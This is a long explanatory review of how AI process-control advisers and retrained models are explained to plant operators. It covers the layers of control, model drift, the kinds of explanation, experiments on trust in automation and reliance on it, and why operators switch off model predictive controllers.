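# Explaining AI recommendations and retrained models to operators in process control

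## Operators, AI recommendations and retrained models

The process industries turn raw materials into fuels, chemicals, paper, metals and food, mostly in plants that run day and night. Automatic controllers make most of the adjustments. Operators supervise the controllers, usually from a control room, step in when something goes wrong, and are responsible for running the plant safely. Machine learning software now also gives operators recommendations, such as a lower temperature for a distillation column or a different flow of cooling water. Engineers retrain its models as the plant changes, and a retrained model may recommend something new in a situation that looks familiar to the operator. The operator then needs an explanation of both the recommendation and the change.

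### The operator's shift

Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021) describe the operator's job in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* ("XAI" is explainable AI), based on their experience of industrial projects, most of them at the automation company ABB. In many plants the automation system supplies several hundred signals, and the operator follows the process across several graphic displays. Events such as foaming in a vessel or flaring (burning off surplus gas) come up fairly often, and the operator usually has to respond fast. Expertise depends heavily on experience with one particular plant. Automation handles most of the work in steady production but offers very little support during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets, when the operator is busiest.

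Operators' work is harder when their adjustments take a long time to show an effect. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from EXPLAIN, a European research project that ended in 2025, lists three goals for the control room operator: keep the process stable, keep quality above the target, and make adjustments before problems occur. In a pulp digester, the vessel that cooks wood chips into pulp, a change takes several hours to show its effect, so an operator can accept a recommendation and finish their shift before anyone knows whether it was good.

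### Layers of control

An AI adviser is added to an existing hierarchy of controllers. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the usual hierarchy, which the table simplifies. The paces are typical and vary from plant to plant.

| Layer | What it sets | Typical pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimiser or AI adviser | The operating point that gives the best economic result | Hours |
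| Model predictive control (MPC) | Coordinated moves towards that point, within limits | Minutes |
| Basic controllers | The position of each valve or the speed of each pump | Seconds |

Most controllers at the bottom of the control hierarchy are PID controllers. Each one compares a measurement with its setpoint (target value) and computes a correction from the current gap, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. Model predictive control (MPC) sits above them and uses a model of the plant to plan several moves at once. The optimiser at the top calculates the operating conditions the plant should aim for.

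The layers need to run at clearly different speeds, or they interfere with each other. In the designs compared in *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024), the slowest unit limits how fast the coordinating controller above it can act. If an adviser issued a new setpoint every minute to a column that takes an hour to settle, it would be reacting to the unfinished effects of its own earlier advice.

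Machine learning can support any of these layers, or replace the optimiser or the predictive controller, so an operator can learn little from the label "AI" about what the software can affect.

The safety system is separate from the stack, with its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves. It stops the equipment when a pressure or temperature crosses a hard limit, whatever the other layers are doing, and an AI adviser does not replace it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with counterparts in six other countries, assigns responsibility for functional safety to humans. It adds that large language models almost certainly should not be used in safety decisions.

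### One recommendation from start to finish

In an invented example, a distillation column separates a light solvent from a heavier product. The product leaves at the bottom and may contain at most 0.50% solvent. No instrument measures the solvent content continuously. The laboratory measures it only a few times a day, so between samples a model called a soft sensor estimates it from temperatures, pressures and flows.

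At 10 a.m. the soft sensor estimates the solvent at 0.30%. The product is purer than it needs to be, so the column is wasting steam. The adviser's model predicts the results of several possible settings, and the adviser picks the cheapest one that keeps the solvent a margin below the limit. The screen shows a recommendation to lower the temperature setpoint near the bottom of the column from 118 to 116.5 °C, with an expected solvent level of 0.42% in two hours and an expected steam saving of 4%.

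The operator can accept the proposal, and the basic temperature controller then closes the steam valve a little. She can also change the proposal and try 117.25 °C first. Or she can reject it, perhaps because she knows that a different feed will arrive at eleven, which no sensor has measured yet.

An operator may also reject a recommendation to test it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an operator who ignores a warning that a pump needs replacing. She has a spare ready and wants to find out whether the prediction comes true. She might then raise the alarm threshold, or look up old cases in which the warning was correct. She would have learned less by replacing the pump immediately, because she could not have seen whether it was about to fail. In the column example, the operator can test the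 prediction by accepting the new setpoint, since a laboratory sample two hours later will confirm or contradict the predicted 0.42%.

In closed loop, the adviser runs the same calculation but writes 116.5 °C directly into the controller. Plants already use PID and predictive controllers this way. When the adviser only recommends a value, the operator gets the explanation before anything changes and can reject the recommendation. In closed loop, she gets it during or after the change, so it mainly helps her decide whether to leave the system on. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it, and asks plants to set thresholds at which control falls back to non-AI systems.

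Kotriwala and colleagues expected in 2021 that machine learning would mostly advise humans, who would make the decisions. *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, a blog post sponsored by a software vendor, likewise places most industrial AI at the stage of monitoring and prediction, with the first systems moving on to recommendations. It compares this with advanced process control (the family of methods that includes MPC), which it says took almost 30 years to get from read-only simulations in the 1970s to trusted closed-loop use. The sponsor sells software for taking AI through the same steps, and the post gives no data for its dates or its estimate of where industrial AI stands, so it is weak evidence for either, though the order of the steps is plausible.

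### Why engineers retrain the model, and why advice changes

A model fitted to last year's data describes last year's plant. CISA warns of "model drift", the loss of accuracy when new data no longer resemble the training data, and notes that alterations to the production process can affect a model's performance. In the column, four ordinary events could prompt engineers to fit the model again:

- Deposits foul the heat exchanger that boils the liquid at the bottom. The same steam now delivers less heat, and the model's forecasts of steam use come out too low.
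- A thermometer drifts and reads one degree low. Refitting can absorb the error, but once a technician repairs the thermometer the refitted model will be wrong. Recalibrating the instrument is the better cure.
- The plant buys a new feedstock with a different composition, outside the range of the training data.
- Steam becomes more expensive. An optimiser that takes the price as an input needs no retraining at all. A controller trained by reinforcement learning does, if the price was part of the reward that shaped its policy, the learned rule from plant state to action.

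The EXPLAIN architecture monitors incoming data for drift, so the software itself can signal that a model may need retraining. According to the guidebook, retraining a complex model takes hours or days.

The operator sees only that the adviser recommended 116.5 °C yesterday and recommends 119 °C today. The plant may have changed, giving the same model different readings. The goal or the limits may have changed, for instance because a customer now demands a purer product. Or the model itself may have changed. Only this last case is re-optimisation in the sense of refitting the model. In the other two, the adviser has used the old model to solve a new problem.

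An engineer who has kept the old model can tell these apart by swapping one ingredient at a time. With invented numbers:

| Readings | Limits | Model | Recommended setpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yesterday's | Yesterday's | Old | 116.5 °C |
| Today's | Yesterday's | Old | 117.0 °C |
| Today's | Today's | Old | 118.2 °C |
| Today's | Today's | Retrained | 119.0 °C |

Of the 2.5 degrees, the readings account for 0.5, the tighter limit for 1.2 and the retraining for 0.8. These shares depend somewhat on the order of the swaps, since a tighter limit may affect one model more than the other. If no sensor registers the fouling, the old model responds to today's readings as if the exchanger were clean, and the effect of the fouling appears only in the last row. Telling operators that the model changed is then true but omits the useful fact that it changed because the exchanger is dirty.

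The wording, and possibly the advice, from advisers built on large language models can also differ between two runs when nothing else has changed. This is because, as CISA notes, their engineers usually build in some randomness.

### Kinds of explanation, and who needs them

A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. For the column, it might show that the solvent estimate is 0.12 points below its usual value and that the bottom temperature accounts for 0.08 points of the difference. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for recommending one action over a named alternative. For example, staying at 118 °C would also meet the limit but would use more steam. A display of predicted consequences shows temperature, solvent and steam over the next two hours, with and without the recommended change. A statement of confidence gives an uncertainty band for the prediction or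 indicates that today's readings lie outside the training data. A version comparison shows where the old and retrained models' outputs differ on the same readings. Some systems also retrieve similar past situations and what operators did in them.

Each kind of explanation is more useful for some questions than for others. In the EXPLAIN Project's trial of an anomaly detector at a power plant, operators rated feature importance, a form of attribution, as the most helpful element because it could direct a colleague in the field to the problem. The same guidebook is less positive about attribution for forecasting, because the method often rests on correlations, while operators think about which change causes which effect. In tests of a dashboard for a flotation process in mining, some participants understood the confidence display, an uncertainty band, better than others. These findings cover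 what people liked and understood, and don't show whether anyone made better decisions.

The operator at the column has only minutes to decide, so she needs the recommendation's consequences, the model's confidence, and perhaps one contrast with an alternative. Kotriwala and colleagues point out that the time to compute an explanation and the time to understand it both matter here, and that they knew of only one publication in explainable AI that had evaluated the time to understand. The control engineer, who has days, wants attributions across hundreds of past recommendations to see whether the model relies on a sensor that it should ignore. He also wants the old and new versions compared over months of plant history. The manager who approves the retrained model needs to know in which situations its advice will differ, which tests it passed, and how the plant can return to the old version.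 Much of this guidance on who needs which explanation comes from project experience, and Kotriwala and colleagues call their own claims theses that still need empirical validation.

### Trust, reliance and three separate questions

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude. A person who trusts an agent (here, the adviser) expects it to help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could lose by it. Reliance is a behaviour. It means acting on the advice. An operator may trust the adviser but have no time to use it, or follow it without trust because her workload leaves no alternative. People in the industry often say that explanations build trust, which is less precise and makes trust sound like something a plant should simply have more of.

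Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and it drifted off course for 24 hours. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. Operators accustomed to single control loops may also switch off predictive control when they do not fully understand or trust its actions, according to *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025).

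Lee and See make two finer distinctions that matter for retrained models. Trust has functional specificity when it attaches to a particular function, such as the solvent estimate, rather than to the whole system. It has temporal specificity when it changes with the system's capability from moment to moment. An operator whose trust lacks temporal specificity will trust a new model because the old one worked well for a year, even though the new one has not yet proved reliable. She may also keep distrusting a model after the engineers have fixed its fault.

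Any explained recommendation therefore raises three questions that need separate answers: whether operators trust the system, whether the explanation accurately describes the model (fidelity), and whether the model is right about the plant.

An explanation can accurately describe why a model made a recommendation even when the recommendation is wrong. When the thermometer at the bottom of the column drifts and reads low, the adviser recommends more heat, and the explanation attributes this to a low bottom temperature. The explanation has perfect fidelity because the low reading did drive the output, but the recommendation is wrong because the column is hotter than the thermometer reads. An operator who finds the explanation sensible will trust the advice more and be worse off for it. A good model can also come with a tidy explanation that has little to do with what it computed.

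Each question needs different evidence. To assess trust, researchers can ask operators about their attitude and observe how they respond to good and bad advice. To test an explanation's fidelity to the model, an engineer can change the input it names and check whether the output changes as expected. Checking whether the model is right about the plant requires a measurement from the plant, such as a laboratory sample or a reading from a second thermometer. The EXPLAIN guidebook advises evaluating a model's performance separately from the accuracy of its explanations, and notes that operators often do not distinguish the two. A convincing explanation can therefore lead operators to trust a poor model.

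## Experiments on trust in automated control and advice

Much of the early experimental evidence on operators' trust comes from a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. Raw milk collects in a vat, a pump sends it through a heater, and a three-way valve sorts it by temperature. Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation from published descriptions in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). In this version, milk between 70 and 85 °C counts as pasteurised, cooler milk goes back to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The participant sets the steam by hand and chooses whether to run the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The score is the share of the milk leaving the vat that ends up pasteurised.

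### Faults in the pump

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, used the plant to study how pump faults affect trust. The pump could deliver the wrong flow, or deliver the right flow while its display showed a wrong one. Either error could be constant (in the rebuilt version, 10% too high every time) or vary at random. After each session, participants rated how much they trusted the pump and how competent, predictable and dependable they found it.

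Trust in the pump depended mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even when the incompetence didn't affect the plant's overall performance.

Lee and See reviewed these and other experiments and found that the predictability of a fault mattered as much as its size. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant error did, probably because people can learn to correct for a constant error. If the adviser at the distillation column always recommended a temperature one degree too high, an experienced operator would soon learn to subtract a degree, but she couldn't correct for errors that varied unpredictably. A fault in one controller also did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

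### How trust falls and comes back

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reports four experiments on a pasteurisation plant that John Lee ran for a doctorate under Neville Moray. Lee and Moray also published on this work in 1992 and 1994. The first experiment tracked trust through temporary and lasting faults. Trust took several trials to fall after a fault began, and several more to rise after it ended.

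A first-order equation describes this pattern. Written trial by trial, in simplified form, it is:

new trust = old trust + *k* × (target − old trust)

The target is the level where trust would settle if the automation kept behaving as it does now. The constant *k*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining gap between trust and the target that closes in one trial. Suppose, using invented numbers, that trust stands at 80 out of 100, a fault lowers the target to 40, and *k* is 0.3. Trust then falls to 68, 60 and 54 over three trials, with the biggest drop first. If a technician repairs the fault and the target returns to 80, trust climbs to 62, 67 and 71. After these three faultless trials, the participant still trusts the automation less than before the fault, even though it works just as well.

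Operators' trust also departs from this equation. When a fault persists, trust falls only until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it, and then it can recover even though the fault remains. When reliability improves, trust often doesn't recover fully. Lee and See suggest that this is partly because operators who have switched to manual control can no longer see how well the automatic controller would have done, so they miss evidence that could correct their distrust.

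An adviser is easier to observe than a pump controller because its recommendations appear on the screen even if nobody accepts them. But if the operator at the column refuses to go to 116.5 °C, nobody finds out whether the solvent would have settled at the predicted 0.42%. Her trust may therefore lag well behind the improvement when engineers replace a poor model with a better one. This is one reason to study ways of showing users how an updated model differs from the old one.

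### Trust weighed against self-confidence

In his second experiment, John Lee studied what makes people choose the automatic controller. Participants tended to use it when their trust in it exceeded their rated confidence in their own manual control, and trust alone was not enough to explain their choices. A time-series model of trust and self-confidence, with a constant for each person's bias towards manual or automatic control, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The third experiment produced similar results with different faults, and the personal biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

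Those percentages are high for psychology, but they probably overstate the support for the theory a little. Someone who ran the pump by hand in the last trial is likely to do it again in the next, whatever the reason, and predicting that repetition can raise a time-series model's percentage.

Other studies in Lee and See's review support the role of self-confidence. When a car navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it and relied on it less than drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their behaviour and performed exactly as well.

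So two operators who trust an adviser equally may treat its advice differently. An operator with twenty years' experience may reject a recommendation that a newcomer accepts, and training that improves the newcomer's manual skills may lower her acceptance rate even if the adviser is working properly. Explaining the recommendation affects only an operator's trust in the adviser, not her confidence in her own skills.

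In laboratory studies, people monitoring highly reliable automation were poor at noticing its failures when they also had other tasks, but caught almost all of them when monitoring was their only task. Experienced pilots who faced rare faults did no better than novices had. In one flight simulation, doing the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes substantially improved detection of later failures. In John Lee's fourth experiment, operators more often checked the automation they distrusted. A control room with several hundred signals and a usually correct adviser closely resembles the conditions in which people missed failures.

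### A replication that came out differently

Jieun Lee repeated Muir and Moray's design with twelve male students in Japan. Three lost control of the vat and crashed the plant, leaving nine for the analysis. A randomly varying display error lowered average trust from 83 to 75 out of 100. Errors in the pump's actual flow had no clear overall effect, although Muir and Moray had found effects of both kinds of error.

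The replication also gave a different result on what trust consists of. Muir and Moray found that the best predictor of trust was at first faith in how the machine would cope with future situations, then the machine's dependability, and only later its predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor at every stage. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, lists the version published in 2021 as a failed replication in its atlas entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*.

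That label fits the order of faith, dependability and predictability. But an analysis of nine people can easily miss a real effect, so it does not show that faults leave trust unharmed. Some participants did not notice the errors, and those who did could not say how control and display errors differed. The rebuilt pump also ran at a default of 20 litres a second, compared with 80 in a picture of the original plant, which may have made the errors harder to spot.

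Higher reported trust still went with more time in automatic mode (a correlation of 0.31) and fewer manual pump adjustments (−0.48). These correlations are less certain than they look, because they were calculated as if 324 runs by nine people were independent observations.

The largest difference was in how much people used the automation. The Japanese students left the pump in automatic mode about 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original study. Jieun Lee suggests that people had grown used to automation in the meantime, and that the difficulty of manual control may have given the students little confidence in their own ability. If so, a plant should be careful about applying reliance figures from the 1990s to operators who grew up with automatic systems. The broad link between faults, trust and use seems more reliable than the detailed account of how trust develops.

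### What an explanation can inform

Lee and See sort the information that people base their trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation achieves now and has achieved in the past, including how often the predicted solvent level at the column has matched the laboratory sample. Process is how the automation works and whether that suits the situation, for instance whether the model takes account of a change in feed. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether the plant is using it for that. For example, an adviser built for steady production may give bad advice during a start-up.

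Most explanations of a recommendation describe the process, or how the adviser reached it. A feature attribution shows which inputs the model used, and a contrast with an alternative setting shows what the adviser was trading off. Neither shows how often the adviser has been right. A confidence score indicates performance if someone has checked it against results, and a plain statement of the conditions the model was trained for explains much of its purpose.

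Trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile. Lee and See advise designers to show operators how the automation has performed in the past, how that performance varied with the situation, how the automation works, and what it is for.

The way advice is presented can by itself raise trust. In one study that Lee and See cite, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. An attribution chart with a dozen coloured bars may likewise persuade an operator because it looks thorough.

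### Confidence scores and attributions compared

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested information about performance and about process on the same task, though not in those terms. They hired 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant saw 40 profiles from the 1994 US census and used eight attributes, such as age and occupation, to judge whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two for each wrong one.

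Participants first practised on 20 profiles with feedback. In the main task they gave their own answer, saw some information from the AI, then chose between their answer and the AI's. Half saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI is right about similar people. Half saw the AI's prediction, while the others had to choose without seeing it. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so each participant met many cases in which the AI was barely better than chance.

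Without confidence scores, people switched to the AI about equally often at every level of confidence. With the scores, they switched much more often when the model was over 80% confident, and seemingly a little less often when it was under 60% confident. The participants shown scores calibrated their reliance case by case, including those who could not see the prediction.

The accuracy of the final answers did not improve. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75% of the time, but the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants, so those who correctly doubted the AI had no better answer of their own.

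To give some participants an advantage over the model, Zhang and colleagues trained a second model without marital status, the most important attribute, and told these participants that they had information the model lacked. This made little difference, which is unsurprising since the second model was 83% accurate on the test data and the full model 84%. An operator who knows that a new feed is coming before any sensor has measured it may have a much bigger advantage over an automated adviser. Zhang and colleagues expect calibrated trust to be more useful in such cases, but they could not test this in their experiment.

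In a second experiment, nine new participants saw an attribution instead of a confidence score. A bar chart showed how far each attribute pushed the prediction above or below the $50,000 line, computed by the Shapley method, which divides a prediction among the inputs. Participants relied on the AI about equally at all levels of confidence, much like those who had seen no extra information, and their accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower. The researchers had hoped that weak or opposing bars would show people which cases were uncertain and lead them to rely on the AI less in those cases.

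A group of nine is too small to show that attributions never help. But an equally small group given confidence scores differed clearly from the group given no extra information, so a similarly large effect from attributions would probably have shown up too. For an operator who has to decide in minutes, the result favours a tested confidence figure over a chart of input attributions.

### When explanations raise acceptance of everything

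In an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to detect deception with the help of an AI, and explanations improved both their acceptance of its advice and their accuracy. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people only 51%, so anything that made people accept more advice would have improved their accuracy, even if they accepted it without thinking. Zhang and colleagues separated the results for correct and incorrect predictions and found that explanations had raised acceptance of both.

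Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested an AI about as accurate as the participants on three sets of tasks. Help from the AI improved the participants' results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. If a plant judged explanations by acceptance rates, this effect would look like success.

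Zhang and colleagues cite several other experiments in which more transparency left trust unchanged. People who could inspect the model, or who received a simpler one, were no more willing to rely on it. Some studies suggested that the extra information could overload users and make their decisions worse.

Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, survey the empirical work and describe the evidence that explanations increase trust as mixed and inconclusive. They think this is partly because many studies assume that a good explanation should raise trust, when an explanation that exposes a bad prediction should lower it. A study that averages over good and bad predictions could then find no change in trust, even if the explanations raised trust in the good predictions and lowered it in the bad ones.

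Visser and colleagues also propose measuring distrust separately from trust. A person can have high hopes for a system and still watch it closely for harm, which is roughly how a good operator treats a new controller. A single scale from distrust to trust can't record both attitudes.

### Would operators do better?

The most obvious objection to these experiments is that the participants were not operators. People paid a few dollars to guess incomes have little knowledge to check an explanation against and little to lose. Visser and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which users' expertise significantly predicted their trust in an AI, so there is good reason to doubt that the results apply unchanged to operators. Expertise could lower trust, because an expert may notice that an explanation makes no physical sense, or raise it, because an expert may be reassured by a familiar-looking explanation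 and stop checking. Trials in a simulated formaldehyde plant and with the operators of a pulp mill come closer to the real setting.

Another reply is that the explanations were weak. A bar chart of eight attributes does not give a reason the way a colleague would, and Zhang and colleagues discuss the limits of their design. Better explanations may well improve reliance. But the same reply could be used to dismiss any unfavourable result, so anyone who claims that good explanations improve reliance needs to define "good" beforehand, by something other than the effect on reliance.

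In some cases, explanations did help people catch errors. In a well-known example, an explanation revealed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In an experiment by Dodge and colleagues, explanations of individual predictions helped people tell unfair models from fair ones by highlighting inputs that the models should not have used.

In these examples the error was visible in the explanation, and people knew enough to recognise it, such as that snow is not part of a wolf. An operator at the column could catch a bad recommendation in the same way if the attribution named a flow meter she knew was out of service. An attribution would not expose a drifting thermometer, because a low temperature reading is a sensible reason to recommend more heat.

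Zhang's participants probably faced the harder kind of error. Their model's logic had no obvious flaw for them to find, and its predictions were wrong mostly because eight attributes are not enough to determine a person's income.

### Measuring reliance

An overall acceptance rate does not distinguish good judgement from a habit of pressing "accept". In a hypothetical example, two plants each receive 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them sound and 100 bad.

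| | Plant A | Plant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound advice accepted | 855 of 900 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Bad advice accepted | 95 of 100 (95%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All advice accepted | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 830 of 1,000 (83%) |
| Sound advice refused | 45 | 90 |

Plant A's operators accept bad advice exactly as often as sound advice, so the plant would get the same acceptance rates by refusing one recommendation in twenty at random. Plant B's operators stop 80 of the 100 bad recommendations, but they also refuse 45 more sound ones than Plant A's operators do. A manager who saw only the overall acceptance rates would conclude that Plant A had the more successful system.

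Operators at Plant B accept 75 fewer bad recommendations and refuse 45 more sound ones, so Plant B does better overall if accepting a bad recommendation causes, on average, more than 0.6 times as much loss as refusing a sound one (45 divided by 75). At the column, refusing sound advice wastes some steam, while accepting bad advice can spoil the product, so Plant B is clearly better. The result could differ at a plant where sound advice often prevents a shutdown.

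A study should report at least the acceptance rates for sound and for bad advice. Signal detection theory combines them into *d*′, which converts each rate to a position on the normal curve and subtracts the bad-advice value from the sound-advice value. It is 0 for Plant A and about 2.1 for Plant B. Under the theory's usual assumptions, *d*′ rises when an explanation helps operators tell good advice from bad, but stays the same when the explanation only makes them more willing to accept advice, which raises both rates.

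Even these rates can overstate the effect of the advice, because an operator may accept a recommendation that she would have carried out anyway. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked people for their own answers first. They reported an agreement percentage, the share of all cases in which the final answer matched the AI's, and a switch percentage, the share in which people switched to the AI's answer. When participants could see the AI's prediction, the switch percentage was calculated only from the cases in which they had first disagreed with it. Suppose that Plant A's operators would have chosen the recommended setting themselves in 800 of the 1,000 cases, and accepted it in all 800. The advice could have changed their minds only in the other 200 cases, and it did so in 150. Agreement is then 95%, but switching is 75%. As with acceptance, a study should report switching separately for sound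 and bad advice.

Questionnaires cannot replace these counts. Zhang and colleagues measured behaviour because earlier work had found that people's stated trust may not match what they do. Ratings can still help explain why reliance changed, especially when researchers also ask about self-confidence, as John Lee did.

In a working plant, the difficult part is finding out which recommendations were bad. If operators accept a recommendation, the laboratory sample or the product will eventually give some indication of whether it was good, though other events during those hours may also affect the result. If they refuse it, engineers have to estimate what would have happened, often with a model that may have the same errors as the advisory system.

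Bad recommendations may also be rare. If an adviser makes only ten bad recommendations in the whole trial and the operators accept two, the observed rate is 20%, as in Plant B, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 56%. In a simulator, researchers decide which recommendations are bad and can include as many as they need. But operators who suspect deliberate errors will probably check more carefully than they would on a night shift in a real plant.

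## Predictive controllers in refineries and chemical plants

Refinery operators were supervising software that made moves they hadn't chosen long before anyone offered them an AI adviser. Engineers devised the forerunner of today's industrial model predictive control (MPC) in the early 1980s, and refineries and petrochemical plants now use MPC widely. Engineers specify the controller's model, goal and limits explicitly, so in principle they can work out exactly why it made any move. But operators switch it off when they can't follow what it is doing.

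### How the controller chooses a move

An MPC runs through the same cycle again and again, often every minute:

1. Read the plant's present state from instruments and soft sensors.
2. Predict with the model how the plant would respond to a series of future moves.
3. Search for the series with the lowest cost that keeps the predictions within the limits.
4. Apply only the first move of that series.
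5. Measure again and start over.

Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, write the problem in its standard form, slightly simplified here:

minimise Σ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) + V(xₙ)

subject to x₀ = measured state, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ) and g(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ) ≤ 0

The sum runs over n steps, from k = 0 to k = n − 1. At each step, x is the state of the plant, u is the controller's move, and d is the forecast of outside disturbances such as the weather. The function f is the model, which turns one state into the next. ℓ is the cost of a step, V is the cost of the plant's final state, and g contains the limits. The solver finds all n moves, but the controller applies only the first, u₀.

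The rest of the plan is provisional. *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) explains that the plant never responds exactly as predicted, so the controller recalculates from each new measurement. An operator may see a steam increase planned for 10:20 that does not happen at that time, even though nothing has gone wrong. Engineers also use a setting called move suppression to reduce the size of the moves. Without it, the controller would try to push the plant faster than is realistic.

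MPC is useful because it acts on predictions, but this also makes individual moves look odd. Naagarajan and colleagues give the example of a greenhouse at 22 °C with an upper limit of 25 °C. The forecast sunshine would bring it to 28 °C three steps later, so the controller starts cooling now. Someone who looks only at the thermometer would see no reason to cool, because the greenhouse is still three degrees below its limit.

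Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, describe how industrial packages split the work into two stages. A linear program, an optimisation in which all the relations are straight lines, first finds the most profitable steady state within the limits. The dynamic stage then plans the moves that take the plant there. The linear program separates manipulated variables (MVs), such as a steam flow that the controller can set, from controlled variables (CVs), such as purity, that it can only influence. It solves:

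minimise Σ costᵢ × ΔMVᵢ

subject to ΔCVⱼ = Σ kᵢⱼ × ΔMVᵢ, with every change within its limits

The gain kᵢⱼ is the eventual change in a controlled variable for one unit of change in a manipulated variable. The best solution lies where limits meet, so the controller holds the plant at several limits at once. An operator would find it very hard to do this with five or ten limits and usually leaves a wider margin. If the controller can't keep all the controlled variables within their limits, it lets the least important ones go outside them, in an order that engineers set beforehand. An operator who doesn't know that order may see a variable drift out of range with no apparent response from the controller.

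### Why operators switch it off

An operator can switch an MPC off and keep the plant running on the basic controllers. In *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control*, Ranjan and Kaisare summarise the common reasons for doing so from earlier work by Forbes and colleagues. Operators went back to manual control when the MPC's move differed from the one they would have made, or when they didn't understand it. Moves were hardest to understand in plants whose units exchange a lot of heat and material, because the reason for a move in one unit may lie in another.

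Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC*, point out that operators sometimes mistake a correct move for a malfunction. For example, an operator of an upstream unit may not recognise that the controller is responding to variables downstream. If she switches to manual, the plant drifts away from its best operating point and she has more work to do.

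*ExAMPC* (2025) calls linear MPC inherently explainable because engineers can analyse its predictions and behaviour precisely. This is fair for an engineer who can consult the equations, but the operator sees only that the steam valve has moved.

Operators also switch controllers off for reasons that have little to do with misunderstanding them. Boder, drawing on 39 years in industrial digital technology, lists several in *Switching off*. The designers may have left out a limit that matters to operators, or the model may have drifted because the unit now runs at a different feed rate. A shift may have missed the training. The controller may be so large that operators switch all of it off to deal with a problem in one part. A few operators prefer to run the unit themselves. An explanation would help with some of these, but if the model has drifted, a good explanation should lead the operator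 to switch the controller off sooner.

Operators themselves cause the problem Boder has seen most often. At one refinery, he was asked to look at an optimiser that had been off for quite a while. Operators had gradually tightened, or "clamped", most of the upper and lower limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, until the optimiser had no room left to improve anything.

For *Plant + Control System + Human*, Krebsbach and Musliner (2003) visited more than five refineries and formally observed operations for more than a week. They found that when advanced control was on, operators took no part in what it controlled, and that in an upset they usually turned it off and took over everything. By the time they took over, advanced control had pushed the plant to the edge of its operating range, where conditions can deteriorate quickly.

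In another incident they studied, a faulty blower cut a cracking unit's combustion air by half. The temperature fell, and a basic control loop would have responded by adding hot catalyst, which would have lowered the temperature further. The official procedure was to lower the temperature setpoint to an abnormally low value so that the loop would not add catalyst. To do that, an operator has to understand the controller as well as the plant. Krebsbach and Musliner call their evidence anecdotal, and they were helping to develop a system meant to solve these problems, but their account of upsets is consistent with Boder's.

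### The MPC Elucidator

In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) began with a cognitive task analysis, which studies what people need to notice, know and decide to do a job. They found that the existing displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not effectively help operators monitor, diagnose or control an MPC. They also noticed that operators or engineers may clamp a limit because of a faulty instrument or unusual conditions. Conditions can take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten the clamp.

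Their answer was the MPC Elucidator, a display developed at Honeywell. It was meant to show limits and other relationships visually, so that operators could see them with little mental effort instead of working them out from numbers. Its designers also applied principles for organising an operator's workspace across screens. They concluded that good interface design can make advanced automation much simpler to operate and easier to understand. This is a design case study, so it is better evidence of the old screens' faults than of how much the new one improved decisions.

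The Elucidator's designers had consulted users extensively, but Elnawawi later heard from industry partners that plants hadn't adopted it as widely as expected. The designers had already pointed out that a visual code can be hard to read and that a large controller has more relationships than one picture can show. Elnawawi's example is the catalytic cracker at the Burnaby refinery in Canada, whose controller has 44 manipulated and measured disturbance variables and 64 controlled ones. Each variable has a measurement, a target and two limits, so there are more than 400 trends to look through when something goes wrong.

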